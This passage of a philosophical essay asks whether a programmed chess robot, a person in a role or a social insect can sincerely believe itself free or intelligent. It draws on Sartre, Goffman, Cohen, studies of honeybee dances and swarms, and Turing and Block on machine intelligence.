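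Most people would call Jones's confession sincere, and Sartre would agree, but he would not count this in its favour. He thought the ideal of sincerity, that people should simply be what they are, is itself a form of bad faith, because it requires them to have a nature as settled as an inkwell's and to report it accurately. Some commentators think Sartre still preferred good faith to bad. Jonathan Webber, for example, argues that people in good faith at least base their beliefs on most of the evidence. Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff reply that this is like preferring a horoscope to a crystal ball. The comparison seems too harsh. If Jones has run away from every difficult conversation for ten years, his record is useful evidence of what he will probably do next, even if it does not force him to do it.

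Sartre's concept of sincerity demands much more than Searle's. A waiter who says "I'm your waiter" believes it, so his assertion is sincere by Searle's condition. He would be in bad faith only if he thought being a waiter settled everything about him, and Sartre's waiter may not think so. New Escapologist's *The waiter, revisited* (2013) reports Gary Cox's view that the waiter acts with deliberate irony and takes full responsibility for his situation, which would make him a model of authenticity. Webber defends the usual reading in *Bad Faith and the Other*. If Cox is right, the waiter can exaggerate every gesture and still mean it when he says the coffee is on its way.

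Unlike Sartre's waiter, who is free but plays at being determined, the robot is determined but says that it is free. Sartre would call it an evasion if the waiter said "I had no choice, it's my job", but an incompatibilist would accept "I had no choice, it's my program" from the robot as true.

In another kind of bad faith, people treat the fixed facts of their situation as if they could dismiss them. Mathieu, the hero of Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason*, insists that he is free of all commitments, although he knows that the woman he has been seeing for years is pregnant. The robot's claim to be free resembles his, but Sartre held that people in bad faith must know the truth in order to hide it from themselves, so a robot that has never seen its program cannot be in bad faith about it.

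Suppose a programmer stores the full program in the robot's memory, but adds a filter that prevents the routine that answers spectators from reading the lines that say the robot's moves are fixed. Sartre considered a similar arrangement when he criticised Freud's idea of a censor that keeps unwelcome drives out of consciousness. He argued that the censor has to recognise what it represses, so it must be aware of what it conceals and is itself in bad faith. This argument is less convincing for the robot, because a filter can block every line containing a certain string of characters without understanding any of them. However, a robot with such a filter is not really deceiving itself, because its answering routine cannot read the blocked lines and so gives answers that are mistaken but honest.

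### Sincere and cynical performers

The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), also compared people at work to actors, but he did not think performing made anyone insincere. He called performers sincere if they believe in the impression their own performance gives, and cynical if they don't believe in the act and don't ultimately care what the audience believes. He added that nobody is in quite as good a position to see through an act as the person who puts it on.

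People can move between these attitudes. Goffman gives the example of an army recruit who at first follows military etiquette only to avoid punishment, and later follows it to earn his fellow soldiers' respect and avoid shaming his unit. He salutes the same way throughout. People who enter a profession that the public reveres, such as medicine, may instead become cynical about ideals they once held.

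If a programmer replaced the technician's recording with a report that depends on whether the robot has compared any moves, the robot's change would look like the recruit's. An audience might notice no difference. But the recruit replaced one attitude with another, and the robot did not start out as a cynic, because the recording expressed no attitude. To be cynical, it would have to believe that it had taken the move from its list of openings and claim otherwise for some further purpose, such as impressing the spectators.

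Goffman's remark that a performer can best see through his own act does not apply to the robot. The waiter usually knows better than his customers whether he is pleased to see them, but a technician with a record of the robot's calculations may know better than the robot whether it compared any moves.

### Believing something as a judge

The recruit's example suggests that a role can shape what a person believes. In his first published paper, "Beliefs and Roles" (1966–67), G. A. Cohen asked whether anyone can believe something *as* the holder of a role. For Cohen, a description assigns someone to a social role to the extent that one can't apply it without attributing certain rights or duties to that person. He excluded descriptions that apply to people simply because they are human. He also distinguished occupying a role from playing it. A real general who refuses to command still occupies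 his role but doesn't play it, while an asylum inmate who acts like a general only plays the role.

According to Michael Rosen in *Jerry Cohen*, Cohen's main claim was that it is inconsistent to say "I believe this as a Catholic" or "I believe this as a father". You either believe something or you don't. Your role may help explain how you came to believe it, but it can't justify the belief.

A judge can sincerely give a verdict that differs from her private opinion of the defendant's guilt. Suppose she has read a confession that the law does not allow her to consider, and is privately sure that the defendant committed the crime, but finds him not guilty. Her verdict expresses her belief that the admissible evidence does not prove the charge, and she still believes that when she goes home. Her role affects what she asserts but not how she believes it, so she need not have one set of beliefs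 as a judge and another as a private person.

Some attitudes do seem to depend on a setting. Philosophy Talk's *Theological Correctness Part II* contrasts factual beliefs, which guide what people do in all practical settings and tend to disappear when evidence contradicts them, with religious "credences", which help make up a person's social identity. If that is right, "I believe this as a Catholic" might be a consistent report of a credence. Soter, writing about friendship, describes another attitude, acceptance, in which people regulate how their beliefs guide their thought and action, much as they regulate their emotions. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his case, whatever she believes about him. Cohen could allow for both attitudes but deny that either is belief.

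Similarly, if a robot has "I am free" stored in its memory and uses the line only to answer questions about freedom, we have no more reason to call that line a belief than to call the lawyer's working assumption one. If the robot said "I believe it because my program makes me", it would be giving, in Anscombe's terms, a cause and not a ground.

According to Jonathan Wolff's *Gerald Allan Cohen* (2011), Cohen drew the larger conclusion that human freedom requires people to believe things as human beings and not to attribute their beliefs to their roles. Rosen thinks this conclusion is only tenuously connected to the rest of the paper, and he seems to be right. A lawyer who took all his opinions from his profession could obey Cohen's rule by leaving out the words "as a lawyer", which would make him more consistent but no freer.

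### Feelings that the job requires

Some employers require feelings as well as words. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), Arlie Russell Hochschild studied flight attendants, whose smiles are part of what the airline sells. Graham Scambler explains in *Sociological Theorists* that she distinguished surface acting, in which people deliberately change how they appear to others, from deep acting, in which they work on the feeling itself. According to her publisher, the University of California Press, "feeling rules" about what people owe to others in a given situation guide them in this.

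Suppose a passenger has been rude. An attendant who smiles at him while still angry is surface acting, and if she tells him it is a pleasure to have him on board, she is insincere. Another attendant keeps reminding herself that many people are afraid of flying, until she feels sorry for him. When she says she hopes he has a comfortable flight, she means it, even though she would not have made the effort if the airline had not required it.

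Deep acting therefore shows that a sincere statement can express an attitude that someone else wanted the speaker to have. This partly supports the view that the robot can be sincere even though its programmer installed its belief in its own freedom. However, the attendant helped change her own feelings and can notice that she is doing it for the airline, whereas the robot took no part in installing its belief. The robot is more like a child whose parents raised her to be polite to strangers, and such a child may also mean what she says.

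### Whether someone who cannot lie can be sincere

The clerk, the waiter and the attendant could all have said something they did not believe. Suppose a programmer builds a robot that can't, because it checks each sentence against its beliefs before asserting it and stays silent if it finds no match. The robot can still be mistaken, but it cannot lie. If sincerity requires the capacity to be insincere, this robot is never sincere.

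The argument for the requirement starts from the idea that asserting something means giving one's word. A witness who says she saw the defendant at the station gives the court her word. She could have lied, and she accepts the blame if it turns out that she did. A fuel gauge can't give its word. If it is wrong, we repair it, but we don't accuse it of breaking its word. A robot that can't lie seems more like the gauge. What it says may be very reliable, but it carries no commitment, because the robot could never have betrayed anyone's trust.

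Against this, suppose a woman loses the ability to lie after a brain injury and then tells her brother that she loves him. He has no reason to think she means it less than she did before the injury, and may even be more confident that she means it. Nor would she mean it less if someone stood ready to stop her from lying but never had to, like Black in Frankfurt's thought experiment.

The second argument is stronger, because the first does not distinguish between a speaker being dishonest and being wrong. A witness who gives her word commits herself to the truth of what she says as well as to her own honesty. If a film from the station shows somebody else, she has to withdraw her statement or explain the film, even if she never lied. The robot can take on the same commitment to truth. It can say that it worked out its move, learn from a technician that the move came from its list, and take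 the claim back. The robot differs from the gauge because it can answer for what it has said, which does not require the ability to lie.

A defender of the requirement might say that honesty is a duty, and that a duty means nothing to an agent that can't break it. Kant similarly thought that the word "ought" does not apply to a perfectly good will, because such a will already wills what the moral law demands. But he did not think this made it any less good. Likewise, we might decide that the robot's honesty doesn't deserve the praise we give a witness who resists a bribe, and still accept that the robot means what it says.

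The ability to revise one's beliefs may matter more than the ability to lie. Grace Helton argues in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* that we are rationally obliged to revise our beliefs when we meet relevant evidence against them, and so must be able to. She does not require a strong inclination to revise them, which leaves room for irrational beliefs. The man who is certain of his wife's infidelity might be able to change his mind even though he never does. A robot with "I am free" locked into its memory could not revise that line. On Helton's view, it therefore does not believe the line and cannot sincerely assert it, however well the line connects with the rest of what it stores. The same reasoning does not show that a speaker must be able to lie. If we are obliged to say only what we believe, it follows at most that we can do so, and a robot that cannot lie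 always does.

The robot also needs some control over whether it speaks. If its loudspeaker announced every belief the moment it formed, its words would be more like a blush than an assertion. The robot that checks its sentences has a little more control, because the check can stop it from speaking. It would have much more if it could also consider whether a true remark was worth making, or whether a spectator had asked for it.

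The check assumes that the robot always either believes a sentence or doesn't. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that "believe" is a vague word with in-between cases. Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff describe a hiring coordinator called Brown who regards herself as a champion of diversity. She hires the white candidate every time, even over an equally qualified minority candidate, and says each time that she really wanted to do otherwise. She is not lying, but it is not clear that she believes what she says. A robot might similarly say that its moves are up to it, yet let any operator take over its arm without registering that anything has changed. Its check would pass the sentence if the right words were in memory, which would prevent lies but would not guarantee that the robot believed what it said.

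### A role and a program

Sartre's argument depends on what looks like the most important difference between the waiter and the robot, which is that the waiter can resign from his job but the robot cannot resign from its program. But if causes determine everything the waiter does, they also determine whether he resigns, and resigning doesn't free him from the laws that govern his nervous system. The robot's whole program corresponds to those laws, and the waiter's job corresponds to something smaller, such as playing chess. A programmer could write a larger program in which chess was one activity among several and the robot stopped playing when it rated another activity more highly. That robot could leave its role in the same sense that a determined waiter can. The original chess robot can't, because its program contains no other activity.

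The rules of a role also need interpretation. Suppose a regulation allows only residents of the city to apply for a permit, and an applicant lives on a boat that he moors there for half the year. The clerk has to decide what the regulation means, perhaps by asking what it is for. A processor does no such interpreting when it carries out an instruction to add two numbers. However, a program can contain rules of both kinds. If the organisers tell a robot to "play in a way the audience will enjoy", its processor will execute every instruction exactly, but the robot will still have to work out whether the audience would prefer a sacrifice or a quick win. It is a further question whether the robot would be following the organisers' rule or only behaving in a way that fits it. The chess robot has no such rules to interpret, since the rules of chess determine which moves are legal and its program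 determines how to rate them.

Finally, people have beliefs outside their roles, so they can compare what the role requires them to say with what they think. The clerk knows that the regulation is stupid, and the attendant knows whether she is still angry. The chess robot has only two sentences and a way of rating positions, so it has nothing to compare its script with. A robot with a wider range of beliefs could tell a spectator, "The organisers want me to say that I worked out every move, but I took that one from a list." Being programmed doesn't rule out such a robot, and it could mean "I worked that out myself" just as a judge can mean her verdict.

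## Whether following rules is enough for belief: bees, ants and wasps

A clerk who interprets a regulation is following a rule, while a processor that adds two numbers only behaves in a way that fits one. Insects seem more like the processor, although some of their behaviour is so orderly that observers find it hard to describe without words such as "tell" and "decide". Honeybees and ants are eusocial, meaning they live in colonies with shared brood care, overlapping generations and workers that don't breed. For decades, philosophers have used them to ask what belief requires beyond orderly behaviour.

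### The waggle dance

A honeybee that returns from good food more than about 100 metres away often dances on the vertical comb inside the hive. She runs in a straight line while waggling her abdomen, then circles back to the start and repeats the run, usually alternating between left and right circles. According to *The cognitive side of communication in social insects*, a 2025 review, the angle between the straight run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun. If the food lies 40 degrees to the right of the sun, the bee runs 40 degrees to the right of straight up. Each run lasts longer when the food is farther away.

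Other bees follow the dancer closely from behind and from the side. *Assessment of Appetitive Behavior in Honey Bee Dance Followers* explains that they can learn both where the food is and what it smells like. They then fly out and search for it. Karl von Frisch, who decoded the dance, thought that instinct mainly governed bees' behavior and that a bee's brain was "not made for thinking".

Anyone who knows the code can state it as a rule and use it to find the food, but that doesn't mean the bee uses the rule. A planet's orbit fits Kepler's laws without the planet using them. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954) that the bee's case differs from both the clerk's and the planet's. He wanted to avoid a regress about language. If learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, the learner would first have to understand those rules,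 and because they are sentences, she would already need a language to understand them.

Sellars's solution was that a creature can behave in a certain way because of a pattern without having any idea of the pattern. A bee makes a particular turn because it belongs to the dance. Sellars explained this by evolution, not by the bee's intention to perform the dance. Groups of bees whose movements formed this pattern survived better, so their descendants make the same movements. The pattern affects what bees do now through the earlier dances that had it, and no bee needs to think about it. Sellars suggested that learning can work in a similar way within one lifetime, as habits that fit the pattern survive and others die out. A child could therefore begin to speak correctly before she could obey a rule of grammar.

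The chess robot's moves are legal for a similar reason, since its programmer kept only code that produced legal moves. If nothing in the robot treats an illegal move as a mistake, it doesn't obey the rules of chess any more than the bee obeys its own rules.

### Bennett's improved bees

Jonathan Bennett tried to say exactly what the bee is missing. In his preface to the second edition of *Rationality* (Bennett, 1986), he recalls being stumped in 1963 by the question of why an amoeba that oozes north, away from a drop of acid, is not at least showing that it thinks there is acid to the south. The book, first published in 1964, used "rationality" for whatever sets human intellect sharply apart from that of every other known species. Bennett began with honeybees, which he thought were plainly not rational, and imagined improving them, rather than asking how much we could take away from human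 speech before it stopped being rational.

As Dennett, in *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality*, retells it, Bennett's starting point was that rules cover the dances but the bees don't *have* the rules. He then made these additions:

1. **Denials.** A creature has a rule only if it can break it. Bennett therefore imagined that bees make a distinctive movement when they know that another bee has just broken the rules, either in her dance or in her flight afterwards, and at no other time. The movement would be evidence that bees treat the rule as a rule.
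2. **Past and future.** Some dances concern food that was there earlier or will be there later, so the bees are no longer confined to reporting what they have just found.
3. **Danger.** Bees can also dance about threats, which gives them more than one subject.
4. **Shared parts.** All dances about the future have one feature in common, all dances about food have another, and so on. A bee that knows the rules can combine these features into a dance about, say, future danger at a particular place.
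5. **Answers to denials.** Other bees can dispute a denial. Otherwise, a single irresponsible bee could deny everything and leave the whole community without reasons for any claim.
6. **Criticism of reasons.** One kind of denial is only for cases in which a bee "knows" that another has given a bad reason. For this, the bee has to appreciate that a good form of argument is good every time and not just on this occasion.

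Dances about particular times and about what is always so allow a bee to respond appropriately to something past or general, not only to what is in front of it. Bennett concluded that this ability separates us from other animals. He did not think that all belief requires language, but he argued that a creature without language could not show, and so could not have, general beliefs or beliefs about the past.

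Bennett had also connected this with self-belief. He once argued that only a creature able to judge the past could think "I think", because that thought needs the concept of oneself, which is the concept of something with a past. He withdrew the argument in the preface because a thought about something that has a past need not be about its past. The correction matters for the chess robot's two sentences. "I worked that out myself" is about the past, so by Bennett's standard a creature would need language to believe it. "It is up to me" is about the present, and his argument does not rule out a creature without tenses believing it.

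Dennett admires this construction but thinks Bennett overlooked a stage between having a reason and having none. A gazelle chased by a lion may leap high into the air, which signals that it is too fit to be worth pursuing. This reason explains why the habit evolved, but neither animal has to understand it. The bee likewise dances *for* a reason without *having* one. Dennett adds that young children make thousands of remarks before they clearly have reasons for what they say, and that by Bennett's standard they would not be communicating.

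### What the followers need to know

Ruth Millikan agreed with Bennett that bees are not rational, but she argued in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) that the dance represents the location of the food because of how the followers use it. The dance's function is to get them to the food, which it normally does only if its angle and duration correspond to where the food is. If an experimenter removes the feeder while a forager is dancing, the followers go to the wrong place and the dance is false. A planet's orbit has no such function, so it can't be false in this way.

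Millikan thought that the bees that follow a dance presumably react to it without identifying what its parts stand for. A bee doesn't need to think that a particular angle stands for a particular direction, or be able to combine what it gets from the dance with something else it knows and draw a conclusion. In a note that Dennett quotes, she says that if having reasons amounts to performing inferences, she agrees with Bennett about why bees are not rational.

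The psychologist B. F. Skinner would have found even this too generous. In a passage reproduced on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* page, he complained that expressions such as "conveys information" add nothing to an explanation by natural selection. But that explanation has to include the fact that the dances usually corresponded to the location of food, since dances that didn't wouldn't have helped the bees. Millikan uses "represents" to name this correspondence and the bees' use of it.

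If she is right, a fully programmed system can have states that are about the world, and can be wrong about it, without understanding those states. On some of the accounts of belief we applied to the robot, that might be enough for a bee to believe there is food beyond the trees. It would not be enough for the bee to have a belief about itself, because the dance gives a direction from the hive and would be the same if any other bee had found the food.

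### The wasp and the cricket

Philosophers' usual example of an insect as a mere mechanism is a solitary wasp. Before a female *Sphex* drags a paralysed cricket into her burrow, she leaves it at the entrance and goes inside, apparently to check the burrow. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. The engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote in 1963 that on one occasion the wasp did this forty times. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routine, and Dennett used it in *Elbow Room* (1984) to express a common fear about free will, that we are like the wasp but less obviously so.

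Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that the wasps' behaviour had varied more than the anecdote suggests. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but in the same account he described another colony where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment on an American *Sphex* around 1900. The wasp stopped making the extra visits after the cricket had been moved four times on one day, four on the next and seven on the last. Wooldridge's probable source, a popular book of 1931, mentions the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's story. Wooldridge left it out, and the philosophers who quoted him did not check further.

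Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test that Keijzer describes, published in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as fifteen places around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten broke out of the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up searching for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was useful, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in badly. Walter Teschner pointed out that some wasps go inside to turn round.

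These results correct the claim that insects are rigid, but they have no bearing on whether insects are determined. A program that counts its visits and skips the check after the fourth is as deterministic as one that repeats the check forever. People who tell the wasp story as a warning about free will confuse rigidity with determinism. The wasp in the anecdote is disturbing because nothing she encounters changes what she does, and determinism does not imply that this is true of anyone.

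Keijzer suggests two reasons why people kept repeating the story. It suited those who thought human minds were different in kind from insects, and those who thought both were machines. He also cites an experiment in which moving shapes stopped looking alive once people could start the display themselves. The wasp may similarly stop looking like an agent because the experimenter can make her start again at will. A spectator might react the same way to the chess robot if a technician kept resetting it and it castled every time. The reaction would reflect something about the spectator, since the robot compares the two moves each time.

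### What bees learn from one another

Researchers long regarded the waggle dance as innate. *A Method for Studying Social Signal Learning of the Waggle Dance* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that tested this with ten colonies of 2,800 bees. Five colonies started with only one-day-old workers, so there were no experienced dancers to follow. The other five had workers of all ages. The researchers trained foragers to visit a feeder 150 metres away, filmed the first dances of five bees from each colony, and filmed the same bees again twenty days later.

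Bees that had never followed a dance still danced at about nine days old, though their runs varied more in direction, their dances were more disordered, and they signalled too great a distance. By the second filming, the direction and order had improved, but the distance was still wrong. Bees from the mixed colonies did not have these problems in their first dances. Ken Tan, one of the researchers, suggested in an announcement by the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2023) that experienced dancers may pass on a way of encoding distance that suits the local landscape.

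The young colonies had no older bees at all, so something besides the lack of dances to follow may have contributed. If following dances did help, the bees learned part of the pattern in the way Sellars thought possible, without anyone stating a rule. Bennett would still want to see a bee react to a bad dance *as* bad, because a novice whose dancing improves might only be picking up a rhythm from the bees she follows.

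A later experiment gives reason not to read too much into such adjustments. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The audience shapes the information content of the honey bee waggle dance*, found that dancers became less precise when few bees followed them, even if the dance floor was crowded with bees too young to follow. A human speaker who took less care without an audience would have noticed that nobody was listening. The dancers, however, seem to lose precision because they move around more between runs in search of followers, which they probably detect by simple cues such as touch.

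Bumblebees have shown the most impressive learning. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box in which a bee could reach sugar solution only by pushing a red tab, and could move the red tab only after pushing a blue one out of its way. Pushing the blue tab earned no reward. Two colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 hours over 12 days, and a third for 72 hours over 24 days, but no bee opened one. To train demonstrators, the experimenters had to put an extra reward under the blue tab and later remove it, which took about two days per bee.

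They then let fifteen untrained bees forage alongside a demonstrator for 30 to 40 sessions. Five of them learned to open the box, although nobody had rewarded them for the first step. Only two of the five went on to open ten or more boxes alone. With so few bees, the comparisons between learners and non-learners are uncertain.

Bridges and colleagues explain how the five bees learned without assuming they grasped that the blue tab was a means to an end. Some demonstrators made two separate pushes, while others squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. All five learners had watched a squeezer, and none of the five bees paired with the other kind of demonstrator learned. Squeezing brings the first step close to the reward, and an observer that follows right behind the demonstrator makes much the same movement herself. She could therefore come to associate the whole movement with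 sugar. Giurfa (2012), in *Social Learning in Insects*, treats how insects achieve such feats as the critical question. In this case, association may be enough. McCarthy would then say that the bee had acquired a new situation-action rule, not that she had compared the consequences of two acts.

### How a swarm chooses a home

Comparison is easier to find in the colony. In late spring, a queen may leave the hive with thousands of workers, which hang in a cluster from a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a hollow tree. The biologist Thomas Seeley describes how the swarm chooses a site in *Honeybee Democracy* (2010). A scout that finds a suitable cavity returns and dances for it on the surface of the swarm, repeating her runs more often for a better site. Other scouts follow her dance, inspect the site and may dance for it too. Each scout dances less after every return trip, so support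 for a mediocre site fades unless new scouts keep joining. Blanchard (2026) observes in *The Mind of a Bee* that the swarm can reach a consensus even though no bee may have visited all the sites.

The swarm decides on a site when roughly twenty to thirty scouts are there together, even if the dancers don't all agree. These scouts go back and make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up for flight. Seeley and Kirk Visscher tested this by putting five good nest boxes side by side instead of one. The scouts spread out among the boxes, so it took longer for enough of them to gather at any one box, and the swarm was slower to leave although the dancing had continued as usual.

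Scouts also interfere with one another's dances by butting their heads against a dancer and buzzing briefly. A dancer that receives enough of these stop signals stops dancing. In a study published in 2012, Seeley and his colleagues offered swarms two identical boxes and marked the scouts at each with a different colour of paint. Dancers received stop signals mainly from scouts that had been to the other box. The researchers' mathematical model indicated that this mutual inhibition can prevent a deadlock between two equally good sites.

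The stop signal is the closest thing in a real hive to the denials that Bennett had to invent. But his bees deny a dance because it breaks the rules. A scout gives the stop signal to discourage dancing for a different site, even if the dance was correct, so the signal doesn't mark the dance as a mistake.

One way to judge whether the swarm is an agent that chooses is to apply a test from Bennett's *Cognitive ethology*, a 1983 commentary on Dennett. Bennett allowed that every event might have a mechanical explanation, but still thought it legitimate to explain some events by a goal, provided the goal picks out a pattern that no single mechanical generalisation covers. A swarm seems to pass this test, because it usually ends up at the best site even though different scouts may find that site at different times and dance in different orders. The explanation "It moved there because that was the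 best home it had found" covers all these cases.

The swarm also meets conditions that some compatibilists set for freedom. Its own evaluation determined which site it chose, and it would have gone to another site if that site had attracted more support. Its process resembles the Blums' machine, in which processors compete to have their information broadcast. In that machine, however, one of the winning thoughts is that there is a choice to make, and no dance has that content. Dances represent sites, and the number of bees dancing for a site reflects how the choice is going, but nothing in the swarm uses these facts to represent the swarm itself as undecided. A swarm could therefore have much of what makes "it is up to me" true without believing it.

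### An ant colony that converses

Someone might object that we can't expect to find the swarm's beliefs by inspecting dances one at a time. Hofstadter made this point with a story in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). An anteater is friends with an ant colony called Aunt Hillary, though he eats some of her ants. He talks to her by drawing trails on the ground. The ants react by changing their own trails, and he reads her answers from the new pattern. No ant understands the conversation. But the ants form teams, the teams form larger teams, and at the highest level, patterns of activity stand for things in the world, as Hofstadter supposed patterns of firing neurons do in us.

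No known ant colony can do this, and the story isn't evidence that one could. But it does undermine the inference from "no ant believes anything" to "the colony believes nothing", since the same reasoning applied to neurons would show that people believe nothing. Likewise, the fact that none of the chess robot's circuits understands chess doesn't show that the robot doesn't understand it.

In the story, Aunt Hillary can answer questions about herself, so some pattern among her ants must stand for her and affect what the colony does next. An actual colony would need such a pattern too. Later in the book, Hofstadter argues that whether a system makes choices does not depend on whether it runs deterministically. He traces our own sense of choosing to a symbol for the self that monitors only some of what goes on in the brain. Biologists have found no such symbol of the colony in ant trails or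 bee dances.

### What the belief would need

Individual insects use information about themselves. A foraging bee can't fly home unless something in her keeps track of where she is relative to the hive. But it can do this without representing the bee, just as a car's milometer tracks how far the car has gone without representing the car. To believe "I am free", the bee would need to represent more than one act as open to her, and to represent those acts as her own in a way that affected what she did.

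Bennett argued in his preface that whether we may attribute a thought involving a certain concept to an animal depends partly on whether we need that concept to describe the pattern in its behaviour. We need "food" and "direction" to describe what bees that follow a dance do, but so far nobody has needed "open to me" to describe anything that a bee, an ant or a wasp does.

An experiment could change that. Suppose a researcher turns on a coloured light whenever she is about to carry a swarm to a box of her own choosing, whatever the scouts prefer. If the scouts stopped searching when the light was on and started again when it was off, their behaviour would track whether the swarm's choice made a difference. Even then, they might only have learned that searching under that light achieves nothing. The evidence would be better if they also stopped the first time they met a quite different obstacle,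 such as a net over the swarm, that made searching equally pointless.

An agent does not have to be undetermined to meet any of these requirements. Chance probably plays a larger part in a swarm's decision than in the chess robot's, since scouts tend to follow whichever dancer they happen to meet, but this brings the swarm no closer to a belief about itself. Even if every movement a bee made involved some chance, she would still lack any representation of her options as hers. A programmer who gave the robot such a representation and connected it to the robot's choice of moves would be adding more rules, and the robot would be as determined as before.

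## Whether a rule-governed system can believe itself intelligent

When the chess robot says "I worked that out myself", it claims some intelligence as well as some freedom. Philosophers disagree about whether determinism rules out freedom, but hardly anyone argues that determinism by itself rules out intelligence. A girl who solves a kind of equation that is new to her shows some intelligence, even if her brain was bound to find the answer. A teacher can test her claim to be good at algebra by setting her more equations, but no comparable test would settle whether she is free.

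We have taken intelligence to be the use of information to achieve goals in varied situations, and this does not require uncaused choices. Philosophers disagree about whether a system could perform as well as any person and still have no intelligence.

### Turing's answer to Lovelace

In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never finished, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do. If that is true of every computer, the robot's programmer deserves the credit for its castling.

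Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replied that Lovelace had no evidence that the engine could learn, but that this did not show it couldn't. He asked who could be sure that his own original work had not simply grown out of what he had been taught. He also reported that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated hurriedly what they would do. He expected critics to say that the machine deserved no credit for this, and they would have a point, since people can be surprised because of their own carelessness. But Turing thought the critics were making a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, which is to assume that a mind that has a fact immediately has all its consequences. On that assumption, there is no merit in working the consequences out. The robot's programmer knew the rules of chess and how the robot would score positions, but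 she did not know that castling was the best move here, which the robot had to work out.

A program can be hard to predict without being intelligent. For example, Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next.

Turing put more weight on learning, and suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. This looks paradoxical, because the machine's rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so they can't change. Turing answered that the rules that change are less ambitious ones with only temporary validity. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, under which legislators can pass and repeal ordinary laws. The teacher of such a machine would often know very little about what happened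 inside it. If the chess robot had learned to value castling from ten thousand games, its programmer would have decided how it learned without deciding that it should value castling.

Turing also discussed the claim that a machine can't be the subject of its own thought. While a machine is solving an equation, he said, we are tempted to call the equation its subject matter. In this sense a machine can be its own subject matter, such as when it predicts the effect of changes to its own structure. A robot that predicted it would play worse with half its memory would have some information about its own ability. It could also be wrong about its ability without malfunctioning. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, which come from mechanical or electrical faults, from errors of conclusion, such as a false generalisation from past cases. A robot that beat ten weak opponents and inferred that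 it could beat anyone would be making an error of conclusion.

### The observer and the fixed program

In a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing said that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we are hardly tempted to think it intelligent. He described an experiment in which someone plays chess against a person and against a "paper machine", a person mechanically following written rules. Turing had tried something like this, and said the player might find it quite difficult to tell them apart.

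This could be a remark about when people call something intelligent. The robot's programmer may then be less impressed than a spectator, but their reactions don't affect whether the robot's claim is true. It could also be a remark about what intelligence is. Some philosophers think that being red consists partly in looking red to normal observers, and intelligence might similarly consist partly in striking suitable observers as intelligent. The robot then could not establish that it was intelligent just by studying its own play, because it would also need to know how it struck other people. It is odd to think that intelligence could depend on this, since a woman alone on an island who works out how to build a boat has been intelligent even if nobody sees her do it.

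In a 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but a programmed computer is "completely determined". To reconcile the two, he suggested that our feeling of free will might be an illusion, or that we might really have free will although nothing in our behaviour shows it. In the second case, a machine that imitated us perfectly would still be a sham. He did not know how to decide between these views. On either view, a machine that imitates a brain has to *appear* free, which he thought was easy to arrange. A designer could make its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or some radium, or could write a fixed program whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know how it works.

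Turing did not think that a random element would solve the main problem of how to make a machine think. For that he returned to Lovelace and agreed that a machine can only do what we order it to do. But he argued that we need not know what our orders will lead to, just as a gardener need not understand germination to plant a seed. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine "had originated something". So he was willing to credit a fully determined machine with an idea without having decided whether anybody has free will.

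### Block's table of conversations

Turing famously proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Many people have taken this as defining intelligence by behaviour. Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no such definition can be right.

Block began by improving the definition of intelligence that relies on a human judge. Judges can be unfair to a machine whose style gives it away, and they can also be gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk privately to ELIZA, his imitation therapist. Block therefore removed the judge and considered the view that a system has conversational intelligence if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This view avoids an objection that defeats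 accounts of pain based on behavior. A good actor can behave exactly as if he were in pain when he isn't, but it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

Block's example is a machine with an enormous table of replies. Its programmers fix a length for the conversation, say an hour. They store a sensible reply to every opening remark a judge could type, then to everything the judge could type next, and so on until the hour is up. The machine only finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the reply stored there. It would answer as sensibly as its programmers, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence it showed was theirs. McCarthy's table for noughts and crosses works the same way on a much smaller scale.

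Block defended a view he called psychologism, which holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. That processing need not be the same kind as ours. If we traded with Martians, enjoyed their films and then found that their minds worked on very different principles from ours, Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they were stupid.

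The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. Suppose the judge makes only thirty remarks, and chooses each from only a thousand possibilities. The number of possible conversations is

```
1,000^30 = 10^90
```

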